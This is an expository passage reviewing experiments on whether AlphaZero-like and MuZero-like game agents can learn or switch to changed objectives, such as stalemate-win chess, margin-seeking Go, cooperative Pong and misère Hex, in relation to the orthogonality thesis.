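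One of Marcus's examples applies to AlphaGo Zero but not to its successor, AlphaZero. Rotating or reflecting a Go board doesn't change the value of the position, so AlphaGo Zero turned each training position into eight. AlphaZero didn't do this in any of its three games, and it still beat AlphaGo Zero at Go.

The obvious reply to Marcus is that the built-in structure contains no strategy. The rules define how a queen moves but not that it is worth more than a pawn. Stockfish's programmers supplied piece values and ways to judge pawn structure and king safety. AlphaZero had to learn all such knowledge itself, and it discovered the twelve most popular human openings in self-play. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) describes AlphaZero as something like a framework for any deterministic two-player game, once someone has supplied the rules and designed the input and output.

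Marcus's argument and this reply are compatible, because AlphaZero can have a lot of built-in structure and still learn all of its strategy. That structure matters for a goal swap only if it favours some objectives over others. Tree search and convolutional layers do not favour winning over losing, but the search is designed for two players with opposed interests and a result at the end of the game. Marcus concludes that the same machinery may well work for other games where chance plays no part and both players can see everything, but that its success is weak evidence about anything less similar.

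Marcus also expected a single system for both board games and Atari to need more built-in machinery than either of DeepMind's existing programs. MuZero, which appeared in 2019, partly supports him. It kept AlphaZero's tree search, added a learned model and a way to predict rewards, and still needed different settings for the two kinds of game. But it needed less built-in knowledge than AlphaZero, because its search no longer used the rules.

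He was also partly right about tree search in Atari, which he thought would contribute little because short-term tactics are enough for most of these games. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that a trained MuZero played Atari games well with a single simulation, which means following its policy without looking ahead, and that it didn't improve beyond about 100 simulations. In Go, much longer searches kept making it stronger. But search did help in Atari during training. In Ms. Pac-Man, MuZero learned faster when it ran more simulations per move, and it did much better than a version that learned without search.

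### What stayed the same

The learning procedure was the same in every game. AlphaZero also kept the same network design for all three board games, apart from the input and output, and MuZero used a similar design for Atari. The procedure was also reliable, since AlphaZero reached similar strength each time Silver and colleagues repeated its training.

No trained ability carried over from one game to the next. Mastering chess gave AlphaZero no head start in Go, which took 13 days to learn in the 2018 experiments, compared with nine hours for chess. Marcus notes that people can transfer some of what they know from one turn-based game to another, but there was no evidence that AlphaZero could. The same intelligence therefore pursued both checkmate in chess and territory in Go only if "intelligence" means the ability to acquire a skill through training.

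## Changing only the objective while the game stays the same

A cleaner test changes only which results earn a reward, so a new board or new pieces can't explain a failure. This change can also be demanding, since it altered every winning move in the heap of stones game.

Researchers have run experiments close to this ideal in chess, Go and the video game Pong. Most of these experiments changed the objective only slightly, and the one that changed it most did not use AlphaZero.

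### Chess in which stalemate wins

A chess player is in stalemate when it is their turn, their king is not under attack, and they have no legal move. The game is then a draw. In Shatranj, an ancestor of chess, the player who forced stalemate won.

Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) restored the older rule in one of the nine chess variants they tested in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*. They wanted rules that would produce fewer draws and less memorised play. They trained AlphaZero from scratch on each variant and on classical chess, with the same settings and a million training steps each time. Each network then played 10,000 games against itself at one second per move and 1,000 games at one minute per move. White's score counts a win as 1 and a draw as a half.

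| Variant | Change to the rules | White's score, 1 second | White's score, 1 minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | None | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| Stalemate=win | Forcing stalemate wins | 53.0% | 51.1% |
| No castling | No castling at any time | 53.3% | 51.3% |
| No castling (10) | No castling in the first 10 moves | 51.0% | 50.4% |
| Pawn one square | Pawns never move two squares | 51.6% | 50.3% |
| Torpedo | Pawns can move two squares from anywhere | 56.8% | 54.0% |
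| Semi-torpedo | Pawns can also move two squares from the third rank | 53.6% | 50.9% |
| Pawn-back | Pawns can move backwards | 51.1% | 50.1% |
| Pawn-sideways | Pawns can move sideways | 52.8% | 50.5% |
| Self-capture | Players can capture their own pieces | 52.6% | 50.8% |

Only Stalemate=win changes the win condition and leaves the moves alone. The other eight variants change the dynamics, so they are not goal swaps.

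AlphaZero learned to win by stalemate, which decided 37.2% of the games that had a winner. Tomašev and colleagues caution that this figure is inflated, because AlphaZero often forced stalemate when it could have given checkmate, which earned the same reward. In classical chess this habit would turn wins into draws, so the trained network was clearly following the new rule.

The new rule seems to have changed the rest of the game much less. White's score rose by 1.2 percentage points at one second per move, compared with 5 points in Torpedo. At one minute per move it rose by only 0.3 points, which could easily be chance in 1,000 games. Tomašev and colleagues also used the network's policy to estimate how many different openings were worth considering in the first ten moves by each side. The estimate was about 4.0 trillion for Stalemate=win, about 2.6 trillion for classical chess, and about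 82,000 trillion when pawns could move only one square.

None of these numbers measures how well AlphaZero played. The same network played both sides, and two equally weak players could also produce a score of 53% for White. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) argues from tests on Chomp and Connect Four that self-play results can hide serious mistakes. A computer can work out who should win from a given position in these two small games, so the tests could count positions in which the player to move should have lost but won because the opponent, the same network, failed to take advantage. The network then trains on that misleading result. Nobody can check chess this way because no computer can solve it from the starting position.

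Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that they had no established opponents to measure the networks against. They relied partly on the judgement of Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the study. They also thought it reasonable to assume that the networks were about equally strong, because most of the rule changes were minor. This assumption is plausible for Stalemate=win, in which checkmate still wins and most winning positions stay winning. But it presupposes that AlphaZero's skill survived the change of objective, so anyone using the study as evidence about goals would want to test it.

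### Winning at Go, or winning by more

Go's rules already count each player's points, so AlphaZero could be rewarded for its margin of victory rather than only for winning. This would change the objective without changing the board, the moves or the way players count points. Under the usual objective, a win by half a point earns the same reward as a win by fifty, and programs trained this way often give points away once they are well ahead.

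Maximising the chance of winning and maximising the average margin can favour different moves. Suppose one move guarantees a win by 1 point, and another gives an even chance of winning by 11 points or losing by 5. The first is better for a player who wants to win, but the second has the larger average margin, 3 points.

Many Go programmers believed that the final margin would be a poor training target because a one-point difference can change the winner, which would make training unstable. Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues tested this belief in *Leela Zero Score* (2022) after finding no published evidence for it. They started with Leela Zero, an open-source program that closely follows AlphaGo Zero, and reduced the board from 19×19 to 9×9. They then replaced the win-or-loss training target with the final margin divided by 81, the number of intersections on the board. The search now maximized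 the expected margin. The program also stopped resigning, since a losing player can still save points.

After 1.4 million games of self-play, the program had stopped improving. It played coherent Go and was far better than a random player, but it lost 14 of 15 games to Carlo Metta, a strong amateur who co-wrote the study. It would not sacrifice a few stones for a larger gain. In balanced positions, it sometimes lost because it played to increase its margin when it could have settled for a narrow win.

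The same researchers had already trained a program, SAI, to win on a 9×9 board. After a comparable number of games, the program trained on margins was about 1,500 rating points weaker than SAI, which implies roughly one win for every 5,600 losses.

It is tempting to conclude that AlphaZero's method can learn to win but not to maximise a margin. Several features of the experiment make this less certain:

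- Pasqualini and colleagues measured how often the program won, and did not compare its average margin with SAI's. Some of its losses may have come from gambling for more points, as its objective encouraged.
- A newly trained network replaced the previous one only if it won at least 55% of 400 games between them. Winning therefore still determined which networks survived.
- Dividing the margin by 81 made each point worth only about 0.012. The search's exploration bonus, designed for wins and losses, may have been too large for such small differences. Pasqualini and colleagues do not report trying another scale.

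The losses to Metta still indicate poor play under either objective. A perfect player who maximised the margin would win every winnable game, because any win has a better margin than any loss. The experiment shows that a small change in the reward can make the same general method learn much less well, but not whether the new objective was harder in itself or the method needed different settings.

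### How SAI seeks a larger margin

SAI pursues larger margins without using the margin as its training target. Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019), in *SAI*, kept the win or loss as the target but varied the number of bonus points that White receives for moving second. The network learned to estimate how the chance of winning would change if the player had x extra points:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(α + x)))

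In this simplified version, α is the expected lead after counting White's usual bonus, and β measures how certain that lead is. If α is 3 and β is 1, the player has a 95% chance of winning. With a 4-point penalty (x = −4), the chance falls to 27%. Trying to win despite a 4-point penalty is the same as trying to win the ordinary game by more than 4 points.

The formula also explains why programs trained only to win give points away. If β is 1 and the lead shrinks from 10 points to 7, the chance of winning falls from 99.995% to 99.91%, and a search can easily miss such a small change. With a hypothetical 10-point penalty, the same mistake lowers the chance from 50% to 5%. SAI's most score-seeking setting always adds a hypothetical bonus or penalty that makes the game look even. Milder settings adjust the score by less. A user can switch between settings without retraining the network, because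 it has learned to estimate the chance of winning at many different scores.

Morandin and colleagues tested these settings against weaker versions of SAI. The table gives the results when SAI played White against the weakest opponent, averaged over three strong networks.

| Setting | Games won | Average margin in games won |
|---|---|---|
| Seeks only to win | 97.2% | 7.5 points |
| Seeks points moderately, but only when ahead | 95.5% | 23.5 points |
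| Always seeks points as strongly as possible | 80.8% | 31.2 points |

Against this opponent, playing for points produced a higher average margin but also more losses. The margins leave out lost games, which could inflate the last setting's average. But White can lose by at most 73.5 points on this board, so even if the last setting had lost every remaining game by that much, its average over all games would have been about 11 points, compared with at most about 7 for the win-only setting.

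Seeking a higher score reduced SAI's wins much more against an equal opponent. When SAI played Black, which starts at a slight disadvantage, its share of wins fell from 30.0% to 0.5% under the strongest score-seeking setting. Because it treated every game as even, it did not detect when it was behind and needed to take risks.

Morandin and colleagues also compared SAI, set to maximize its score, with a strong Leela Zero network whose only objective was winning. Both played White against the same weak version of SAI. Leela Zero won all 200 of its games and SAI won 194. Two strong amateurs then scored 20 games from each program without knowing which had played them. SAI's average margin was 16.0 points and Leela Zero's was 6.3. Each program therefore did better at its own objective.

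SAI also beat Hayashi Kozo, a Japanese professional, in all three games of a match. It then played five games against Oh Chimin, a Korean amateur of professional strength, with a points penalty that grew as it won. It won at 0, 2 and 4 points, then lost one game and won another at 6. Morandin and colleagues call SAI superhuman on this evidence, but it played all eight games in its ordinary setting, in which it plays only to win. The games therefore don't show that its score-seeking settings are superhuman. They do give a little evidence about a different objective, since winning with a 6-point penalty means winning the ordinary game by more than 6 points.

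KataGo, another strong Go program, also has winning as part of its objective. According to Pasqualini and colleagues, it maximises a combination of the chance of winning and a curved function of the margin. In both programs, points were added to the original objective of winning, so neither is an example of a successful switch from winning to score alone.

### Winning sooner

Schmidt and colleagues tested another objective, the speed of a win, in a game small enough for a computer to play perfectly. Two chess kings start at opposite ends of a board three squares wide and nine long. A player wins by reaching the far end or capturing the other king. If nobody has won after 180 moves, the game is a draw.

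Schmidt and colleagues compared three main ways of rewarding the agent. The first gave the usual +1, 0 or −1 for a win, draw or loss. The second gave more for quick wins and took away less for slow losses, on a scale the researchers chose. The third, their own method, ranked all outcomes from the fastest win to the fastest loss and based the reward on the share of recent games with worse outcomes. An outcome better than 80% of recent ones would earn 0.8, or 0.6 after the researchers rescaled the rewards to run from −1 to +1.

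After each round of training, each agent played 18 games against a perfect player. The agents with the hand-chosen scale were the fastest to learn perfect play. The agent that used the ranking started slowly because it had no earlier games for comparison, but it also learned to win in as few moves as possible. The agents with the usual reward never fully matched the perfect player, partly because they didn't try to delay their losses.

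An agent rewarded only for winning gains nothing by winning quickly or delaying a loss, so this last failure did not count against its own objective. But during training, the agent also wasted so many moves in winning positions that games reached the move limit and became draws. Rewarding speed therefore also helped with the original objective of winning.

The perfect player provides an exact standard for the new objective, which the chess and Go studies lack. However, the game is tiny and the objective still includes winning. Schmidt and colleagues suggested using their ranking to seek larger margins in Go, but they did not test it.

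### From competition to cooperation in Pong

In the video game Pong, two players move paddles to hit a ball back and forth, and a player scores when the other misses. In *Multiagent cooperation and competition with deep reinforcement learning* (2017), Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues trained both players and changed only the rewards. They released a preprint in 2015, before AlphaZero existed.

The players learned through deep Q-learning, the method behind DeepMind's 2015 Atari program, which had no tree search. A neural network estimates the total future reward from each possible action, and the program usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Each paddle had its own network, so the players could learn separately.

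A player who missed the ball always received −1. The researchers varied the reward for scoring, ρ, from +1 to −1. At ρ = +1, the players had opposite interests, as in ordinary Pong. At ρ = −1, both players received −1 whenever either missed, so they shared an interest in keeping the ball in play. Everything else stayed the same, except that the researchers rescaled the rewards so that each version gave an equally strong training signal.

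The two objectives produced very different play. The competitive players served quickly and often hit the ball at steep angles, so it bounced off the top or bottom wall about once between paddles. The cooperative players learned to send the ball straight across, with almost no bounces. In every game, both paddles eventually settled at the top edge and passed the ball back and forth. This position helped because the players still made occasional random moves during testing, and a paddle at the top could drift only downward.

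The cooperative players also avoided serving. Once the ball was in play, they could only lose points, so the best choice under their reward was never to start. They took about 400 time steps to serve, the delay expected from chance alone, since 1% of their actions were random and serving was one of four possible actions. Tampuu and colleagues wanted them to learn to keep the ball in play for as long as possible, but refusing to play was just as good under the reward.

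Intermediate rewards produced intermediate behaviour. Whenever ρ was zero or below, the players avoided serving. Bounces off the walls stayed common as long as scoring wasn't punished, and became rarer as the punishment grew. At ρ = −0.75, the players reached stable cooperation in some games but not others. Keeping the ball in play forever would have been best for both, but a player who doubted that this was possible could still gain by making the other miss, since scoring gave −0.75 and missing gave −1.

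This is the largest change of objective among these experiments, because it reverses the reward for scoring and turns opponents into partners. AlphaZero's search relies on the players being opposed, so it would have to be modified to work with the same change.

The evidence of skill is less complete, because Tampuu and colleagues tested only the competitive players against new opponents. These players beat a program trained against Pong's built-in opponent by an average of 21–2, and lost by an average of only 1.3 points to the best of four hand-written programs. The cooperative players could keep a rally going with the partner they had trained with, but they never played with a new one, so nobody knows whether they had learned to cooperate in general.

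### Chess players rewarded for being different

Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying AI*, gave AlphaZero a second objective in chess. They trained ten players within a single network, which received a label saying which player it was. One player, called player 0, cared only about the result. The other nine maximised a weighted sum:

reward = λ × result + (1 − λ) × diversity reward

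The diversity reward depends on where each player's pieces tend to stand during a game. It encourages a player to reach positions unlike those of the most similar other player. Once the two are different enough, the reward falls to zero, and if they move further apart, it pulls them back together. The researchers designed it this way because adding a reward only for being different tends to produce players that are good or different, but not both.

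The players did develop different styles. Player 3 castled later than most, and player 5 preferred to put a bishop on the long diagonal beside its king. Across 3,233 openings, the ten players chose an average of 2.45 different moves per position when each ran 400 simulations.

Zahavy and colleagues then tested the team against an AlphaZero they had retrained with the same computing budget. It was a strong opponent that did as well against Stockfish as the original AlphaZero. The ten players had to split the same number of training games that AlphaZero had to itself, yet most of them were stronger than AlphaZero. Player 0 scored 54.25% against it, a lead of about 30 rating points. Some of the players with a diversity reward were almost as strong as player 0. For example, player 2 did slightly better than player 0 with White, and player 9 did slightly better with Black.

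The study reports a larger lead of 50 points for the team as a whole. The researchers chose a player for each opening based on its results in other games from that opening, so the lead shows the benefit of having several specialists to choose from. It does not mean that any one player became 50 points stronger by seeking diversity, and the strongest player overall was the one without a diversity reward.

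The experiment is good evidence that AlphaZero can learn an additional objective and remain superhuman at chess. But the change to the objective was modest, because all ten players were still rewarded for winning and the diversity reward disappeared once they were different enough. The experiment provides little evidence about how well AlphaZero would learn an objective that conflicted with winning.

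### The missing test: a fully inverted game

A stronger test would train AlphaZero on a game that reverses the usual win condition and compare it with expert players of that game. Misère chess and misère Hex, in which the player who connects two sides of the board loses, would be cleaner tests than antichess because they can keep the ordinary moves. In antichess, a player wins by losing all their pieces, but the game also changes the dynamics by making captures compulsory and removing the special rules that protect the king.

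It is unclear whether anyone has trained AlphaZero or MuZero to superhuman strength in such a game. A brief search of research papers for antichess found no such result, but it could have missed one. Without such a result, no experiment described here combines a large change of objective with strong evidence of skill.

| Experiment | Size of the change in objective | Evidence of competence at the new objective |
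|---|---|---|
| Chess with Stalemate=win | Small: one kind of draw becomes a win | Moderate: AlphaZero used the new rule and a former world champion assessed its play, but it had no outside opponents |
| Go trained on the margin | Moderate: the size of a win or loss now matters | Weak: the program lost 14 of 15 games to an amateur, and nobody compared its margins with another program's |
| SAI with a 6-point penalty | Small: it must win by more than 6 points | Moderate: it won one of two games against a player of professional strength |
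| SAI seeking points | Moderate: it risks losing to win by more | Moderate: it won by more against weak programs, but did not play humans in this setting |
| Quicker wins with two kings | Small: winning still comes first | Strong, but in a tiny game: it matched a perfect player |
| Cooperative Pong, using deep Q-learning | Large: scoring brings a punishment and opponents become partners | Moderate: the players kept long rallies going, but only with the partner they had trained with |
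| Chess with a diversity reward | Small: winning still earns a reward | Strong: most players beat a retrained AlphaZero while playing in different styles |
| Antichess or another fully inverted game | Large: the usual loser wins | None found for AlphaZero or MuZero at superhuman level |

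## Changing the goal of an agent already trained

Testing the exchange reading of the orthogonality thesis requires changing the goal of an agent that is already trained. The board game Hex suits this test unusually well. Two players take turns placing stones on a board of six-sided cells, and each tries to connect their own two sides with an unbroken chain. Draws are impossible. Misère Hex has the same board and moves, but the player who completes a chain loses.

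### Ordinary Hex networks playing misère Hex

In *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants*, Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021) trained networks with Polygames, an open-source program that learns much as AlphaZero does. They chose nine board games with two to six variants each, and trained a separate network on each variant for 20 hours, using eight graphics processors. They then took a network trained on one variant and, without training it further, had it play a second variant against the network trained on that second variant. Each match lasted 300 games, and both sides ran 800 simulations per move.

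When the network trained only on ordinary Hex played misère Hex, the search guided by it scored finished games by the misère rules. Both versions of Hex use the same input and output, so the researchers could copy every parameter unchanged. The networks also work on boards of any size, so the effect of changing the win condition can be compared with the effect of changing only the board size. The table shows how often the transferred network won.

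| Trained on | 7×7 | 9×9 | 11×11 | 13×13 | 19×19 | Misère 11×11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | – | 38.3% | 14.7% | 76.7% | 91.7% | 0% |
| 9×9 | 21.7% | – | 56.3% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 11×11 | 20.3% | 30.3% | – | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 13×13 | 4.7% | 0.7% | 0% | – | 100% | 0% |
| 19×19 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | – | 0% |
| Misère 11×11 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | – |

The 11×11 network won none of its 300 games of misère Hex, and the misère network won none of its 300 games of ordinary Hex on the same board. If the games were independent, a true win rate above about 1% is unlikely in either case. In a later summary of this research, *Towards a General Transfer Approach for Policy-Value Networks*, Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2024) count any win rate well above 0% as some degree of success. Transfer failed in both directions even by that generous standard.

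The scores of 100% on large boards are less impressive because the opponents were weak. Games on a large board last longer and need more computation, so the networks for those boards completed less training in their 20 hours. On the smaller boards, where its opponents had trained more, the 11×11 network won only 20% to 30% of its games. Gao, Yan and colleagues also found that a Hex network trained on one board size could play well on larger and smaller boards without further training.

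A network can score zero even when the win condition stays the same, as the 19×19 network did on every smaller board. But the 11×11 network was clearly competent at ordinary Hex, so general weakness does not explain its failure at misère Hex. The misère network lost all 300 games on the 19×19 board even to a very weak opponent, which had lost at least 91% of its games there to each of the other ordinary Hex networks.

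Other results in the same study suggest that smaller changes of objective lower performance less. In Broken Line, players win by making a diagonal line of a given length. A network trained to make lines of four won 19% of its games when the target became three, and one trained on three won 6% when the target became four. Networks trained on lines of five and six each scored nearly 50% at the other's game. However, almost every pairing in Broken Line still scored about 50% after more training, so these games may have ended in draws or been won by whichever side had the advantage.

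A network can sometimes still play well after a large change in dynamics if the objective stays the same. One trained on Minishogi, a version of shogi on a 5×5 board, won 97% of its games of full shogi against a shogi network. But that opponent was evidently weak, since it also lost about half its games to a network trained on Hasami Shogi, a much simpler game with one kind of piece.

All these networks were small. The Hex networks had 222,464 parameters each, and Soemers and colleagues did not test them against people or established Hex programs. The results show that modest players could not switch to the opposite objective, but they are not direct evidence of what would happen to a superhuman player.

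### Why the old network misled the search

A trained policy summarizes earlier searches, and the value summarizes how games turned out when both players pursued the old objective. A network trained on ordinary Hex gives high probabilities to moves that help complete a chain and high values to positions where a chain is nearly complete. In misère Hex, these are often the moves and positions to avoid.

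Changing the win condition in the search helps only near the end of a game. On an 11×11 board, a chain across the board needs at least 11 stones, so the game cannot end before the 21st move. By the time the search reaches the end of the game, the position may already be lost.

The policy also keeps the search away from good moves. Suppose the old policy gives the best misère move a probability of 0.001, and untried moves start with a value of 0. After 800 simulations, AlphaZero's scoring formula gives this move a score of about 1.25 × 0.001 × √800, or 0.035. If the network's top-ranked move keeps an average value of 0.5, the search will not try the better move in those 800 simulations.

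As with the heap of stones, reversing the sign of the old values would not solve the problem.

The old network may have contained something useful even though it scored zero. A network with no skill would also lose every game to a competent opponent. Soemers and colleagues did not test an untrained network for comparison, so it is unclear whether the old network's guidance was worse than none.

### What further training recovered

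Soemers and colleagues next trained each transferred network on its new variant for another 20 hours. They played it against the same opponent as before, which had trained for 20 hours on that variant alone. A score well above 50% suggests that the earlier training helped, because both networks had trained for the same time on the new variant.

In a second version of the experiment, they randomly reinitialized the last layers before the policy and value outputs. They hoped this would stop the old policy from spoiling the first new self-play games.

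| First trained on | Then trained on | Games won | Games won with last layers reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 11×11 | Misère 11×11 | 98.3% | 93.0% |
| Ordinary 9×9 | Misère 11×11 | 93.7% | 96.3% |
| Ordinary 19×19 | Misère 11×11 | 3.3% | 0.7% |
| Misère 11×11 | Ordinary 11×11 | 45.3% | 41.0% |
| Misère 11×11 | Ordinary 19×19 | 21.7% | 84.0% |
| Ordinary 7×7 | Ordinary 11×11 | 81.3% | 74.0% |
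| Ordinary 9×9 | Ordinary 11×11 | 73.0% | 72.7% |

Training on ordinary Hex on the 9×9 or 11×11 board seems to have prepared the networks very well for misère Hex. One plausible explanation, which nobody checked by examining the networks, is that both games require a player to recognise which stones will end up connected, and the networks could reuse that ability once they had learned to avoid connecting.

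The benefit went in only one direction, since 20 hours of training on misère 11×11 Hex gave no advantage in learning ordinary Hex on the same board. The same amount of training on ordinary Hex on a smaller board gave a clear advantage, so in this case training with the same objective helped more than training on the same board.

Earlier training sometimes hurt performance on the new task. The network that started on the 19×19 board won only 3.3% of its games of misère Hex after retraining. The misère network won 21.7% of its games on the 19×19 board after retraining, but 84% when its last layers were reset before retraining. This improvement fits the idea that an old policy can spoil new training by generating bad games to learn from. But earlier training also hurt performance when the objective stayed the same. In Diagonal Hex, where chains run diagonally between cells, a network moved from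 the 19×19 board to the 11×11 board lost every game even after retraining.

The individual figures are also unreliable. Soemers and colleagues repeated their transfers from Diagonal Hex to ordinary Hex after matching the sizes of the networks. These networks already had the same number of parameters, so the second set of results appears to be a repeat of the first. After transfer from 7×7 Diagonal Hex to 11×11 Hex, the network won 15% of its games in the first set and 56% in the second. When the new game was misère Hex, the figures were 49% and 9%.

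The evidence that training on ordinary Hex helps with misère Hex is stronger than this, because all four results from the 9×9 and 11×11 boards were at least 93%. But all four came from matches against the same misère network, which may have been weak.

### What MuZero's model keeps

MuZero learns a model of what each move leads to, but *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick et al., 2020) points out that this model learns only from predicting rewards, values and policies. If the model described the dynamics fully, a new goal would need only a new way of scoring outcomes. Because it may not, MuZero's goal may be no easier to change than AlphaZero's.

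Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give this approach a precise definition. For a policy that chooses the next action and a function v that assigns values to states, one step of planning calculates

expected value of [ r + γv(s′) ]

where r is the next reward, s′ is the next state and γ is the discount. A model is value equivalent to the real environment if it gives the same answer as the environment for every policy and every function v in a chosen set. It does not have to resemble the environment in any other way.

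In *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), Grimm, Barreto and colleagues extend the idea to any number of steps, so that the model only has to give the correct long-run value of each policy. They argue that MuZero's training loss is an upper bound on a measure of the errors in these values, so reducing the loss pushes the model towards value equivalence. The definition depends on the reward, so a model that is value equivalent under one objective may not be under another.

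In a game where players take turns removing one, two or three stones from a heap, and taking the last stone wins, such a model could leave out the size of the heap. A perfect player needs to know only the remainder when the number of stones is divided by 4, so a model that stored only this remainder would predict perfect play correctly.

It would fail for other policies. Suppose both players always take three stones, or all of them if fewer than three are left. The player to move then loses with 4 stones and wins with 8, but the model has the same representation for both heaps because both have a remainder of 0.

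The same model would still work for the misère variant, in which the player to move loses whenever the remainder is 1. It would be useless if players scored a point for every turn the game lasted, because it could not distinguish 5 stones from 21, which have the same remainder. A value-equivalent model may therefore work after one change of goal but not another. MuZero's training neither requires nor rules out such a bare model, so researchers have to test what its models contain.

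He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, trained 30 MuZero agents to balance a pole on a cart, 30 to land a spacecraft and 20 to play Breakout. They then compared the total reward that each agent's model predicted for a sequence of actions with the total reward that the real task gave.

The models were accurate a step or two ahead when the agent followed its own policy, but their errors grew for predictions further ahead. Errors were also larger for action sequences that the agent was unlikely to choose. In the first two tasks, models from early in training were very inaccurate when used to evaluate the policies that the same agents later learned.

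He and colleagues also tested whether the model could support planning without help from the old policy. They replaced the policy with equal probabilities for all actions and the value network with random play inside the model. The search still worked somewhat in the pole task, but far less well than the same search using the real dynamics. It failed completely in the spacecraft task and in Breakout.

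He and colleagues never changed the reward, but their result is closely relevant to changing an agent's goal. A new goal usually calls for actions that the old policy would rarely choose, and the model is least accurate for those actions. Someone who discarded the old policy and value because they served the old goal would be left with something like the search that failed. That person would also have to replace the model's reward predictions.

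In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) looked more directly at what the model stores. They trained MuZero on 9×9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row), Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man and Pong. They also added a decoder network to turn MuZero's internal states back into boards or screens.

The decoded boards were accurate for positions like those the agent had recently played. They were blurry for positions from early in training, for illegal moves and for predictions many moves ahead. In the Atari games, the decoder often blurred or lost small moving objects, including the ball in Breakout.

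MuZero played well despite errors in its predicted values, partly because its search averages many of them. In Go, some values were too high and others too low, so averaging cancelled much of the error. Averaging does not correct for a changed goal, because if all the values estimate the old objective, their average is only a more accurate estimate of that objective.

In Gomoku, the win condition was built into the network's predictions, and the model's values also continued to reflect who had won. In one search, Black completed five in a row and White then did the same, but the value still correctly favoured Black. Values generally stayed accurate for about ten moves after a game should have ended.

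### Flexible in design, costly to switch

Beren Millidge's *Orthogonality is expensive* distinguishes orthogonality in design, which means that people can build a system to pursue any goal, from orthogonality at runtime, which means that a single system can switch between arbitrary goals while it operates. Millidge argues only that orthogonality at runtime is expensive. He moved the distinction from a footnote into the main text after a reader objected that orthogonality in design was the core of the thesis.

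An agent that keeps its planner separate from its reward can switch goals easily, but it has to plan in full at every step. In 11×11 Hex, an exhaustive search four moves ahead from the empty board would have to consider about 204 million sequences.

A learned policy avoids this work but serves only one goal. Learning a narrower model of the world saves more work, because the system can ignore anything that does not affect its present reward. A system ready for any goal would have to keep all that information and give up shortcuts that work for only one goal. Millidge connects this trade-off to the no-free-lunch theorems, which concern the limits of any single method across all possible problems.

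The Hex experiments fit his distinction well. The same algorithm trained networks for both ordinary and misère Hex, but neither network could play the other game. The result also shows that changing a system's goal can fail even if only one part of the system is tied to the old goal. In Polygames, as in AlphaZero, the rules, the search and the win condition are separate from the network. The researchers changed the win condition correctly, but the system still lost every game because it used the old network.

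The results are less clear about how much retraining a change of goal requires. Twenty hours of retraining were enough for the network trained on ordinary 11×11 Hex to overtake one trained only on misère Hex. Soemers and colleagues did not report how soon it caught up, so it could have needed much less time. When a network trained on misère Hex was retrained on ordinary Hex on the same board, the earlier training appears to have saved no time.

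Guei and colleagues' experiment is some evidence against one part of Millidge's argument. Their decoder made MuZero store more about the board or screen than its objective required, yet the agents played about as well as agents trained without it. They were somewhat stronger in Go, Gomoku and Ms. Pac-Man, and slightly weaker in Breakout and Pong. An agent can therefore keep extra information without becoming much worse at its present goal, although training the decoder takes additional computation. Guei and colleagues did not try changing the reward, so it is unknown whether the richer model would make it easier to switch to a new goal.

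### Networks that can switch between objectives

An agent can switch goals easily if its training has prepared it for each of them. One way to do this is to give the network a description of the current goal as an extra input, which is called goal conditioning. Zahavy and colleagues trained a chess network this way, with labels for ten players. Changing the label changes the goal immediately, without an obvious loss of strength.

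In this case, orthogonality at runtime was easy to achieve. But all ten players were rewarded for winning, so much of what the network learned for one player was useful for the others. Adding a label for a player rewarded for being checkmated would not make the network pursue that goal until someone trained it to.

The Go program SAI also has a narrow range of goals. Without retraining, it can switch between trying to win by 1 point and trying to win by 10, because both goals depend on the same estimate of the score. It has no setting for misère Go, in which both players would try to finish behind.

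A commenter on Millidge's essay suggests that foundation models, which are large networks trained on very broad data, can pursue any goal that would be plausible in that data. This range would be far wider than ten styles of chess, but it would still be limited by what the training covered.

A technique called successor features separates the reward from the stored skill more explicitly. André Barreto and colleagues proposed it in 2017, and *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2019) describes it as a way to evaluate a policy quickly across many tasks. Designers choose some features of events that could matter, and the agent learns how much of each feature a policy will produce. The value of the policy under any reward that is a weighted sum of these features is then

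value = w₁ψ₁ + w₂ψ₂ + …

where each ψ is the expected amount of a feature and each w is the reward for one unit of it.

Suppose one policy collects 6 apples and 2 gems on average, and another collects 1 apple and 5 gems. If only apples earn a point, the policies are worth 6 and 1. If each gem earns a point and each apple loses one, they are worth −4 and 4. The agent can switch to the better policy without further experience.

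The method cannot handle an objective that depends on something the designers left out, such as the colour of the apples. Even when it correctly evaluates its policies under a new objective, none of them may be good. If each apple or gem loses the agent a point, the two policies score −8 and −6, but an agent that stood still would score 0.

Two-player games add another difficulty, because the amounts a policy collects depend on what the opponent does. In self-play, changing the agent's goal also changes its opponent, so the stored estimates would apply to games against the previous opponent.

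## Objectives the same method fails to learn

The method behind AlphaZero and MuZero has mastered many games, but it does not learn every objective people give it. MuZero scored almost nothing in a few Atari games, and in the simple game of Nim, AlphaZero's method has missed winning moves that a short formula finds at once.

### Rewards that the agent rarely finds

MuZero stayed below the human tester in six of the 57 Atari games. Schrittwieser and colleagues report these average scores:

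| Game | Random play | Human tester | MuZero | Human-normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 4,753 | 0 | 0.0% |
| Venture | 0 | 1,188 | 0.4 | 0.0% |
| Pitfall | −229 | 6,464 | 0 | 3.4% |
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 15,300 | 22.0% |
| Solaris | 1,236 | 12,327 | 57 | −10.6% |
| Skiing | −17,098 | −4,337 | −29,968 | −100.9% |

Even the 3.4% in Pitfall is generous. Random play loses points there, so an agent that gains and loses nothing gets 3.4%.

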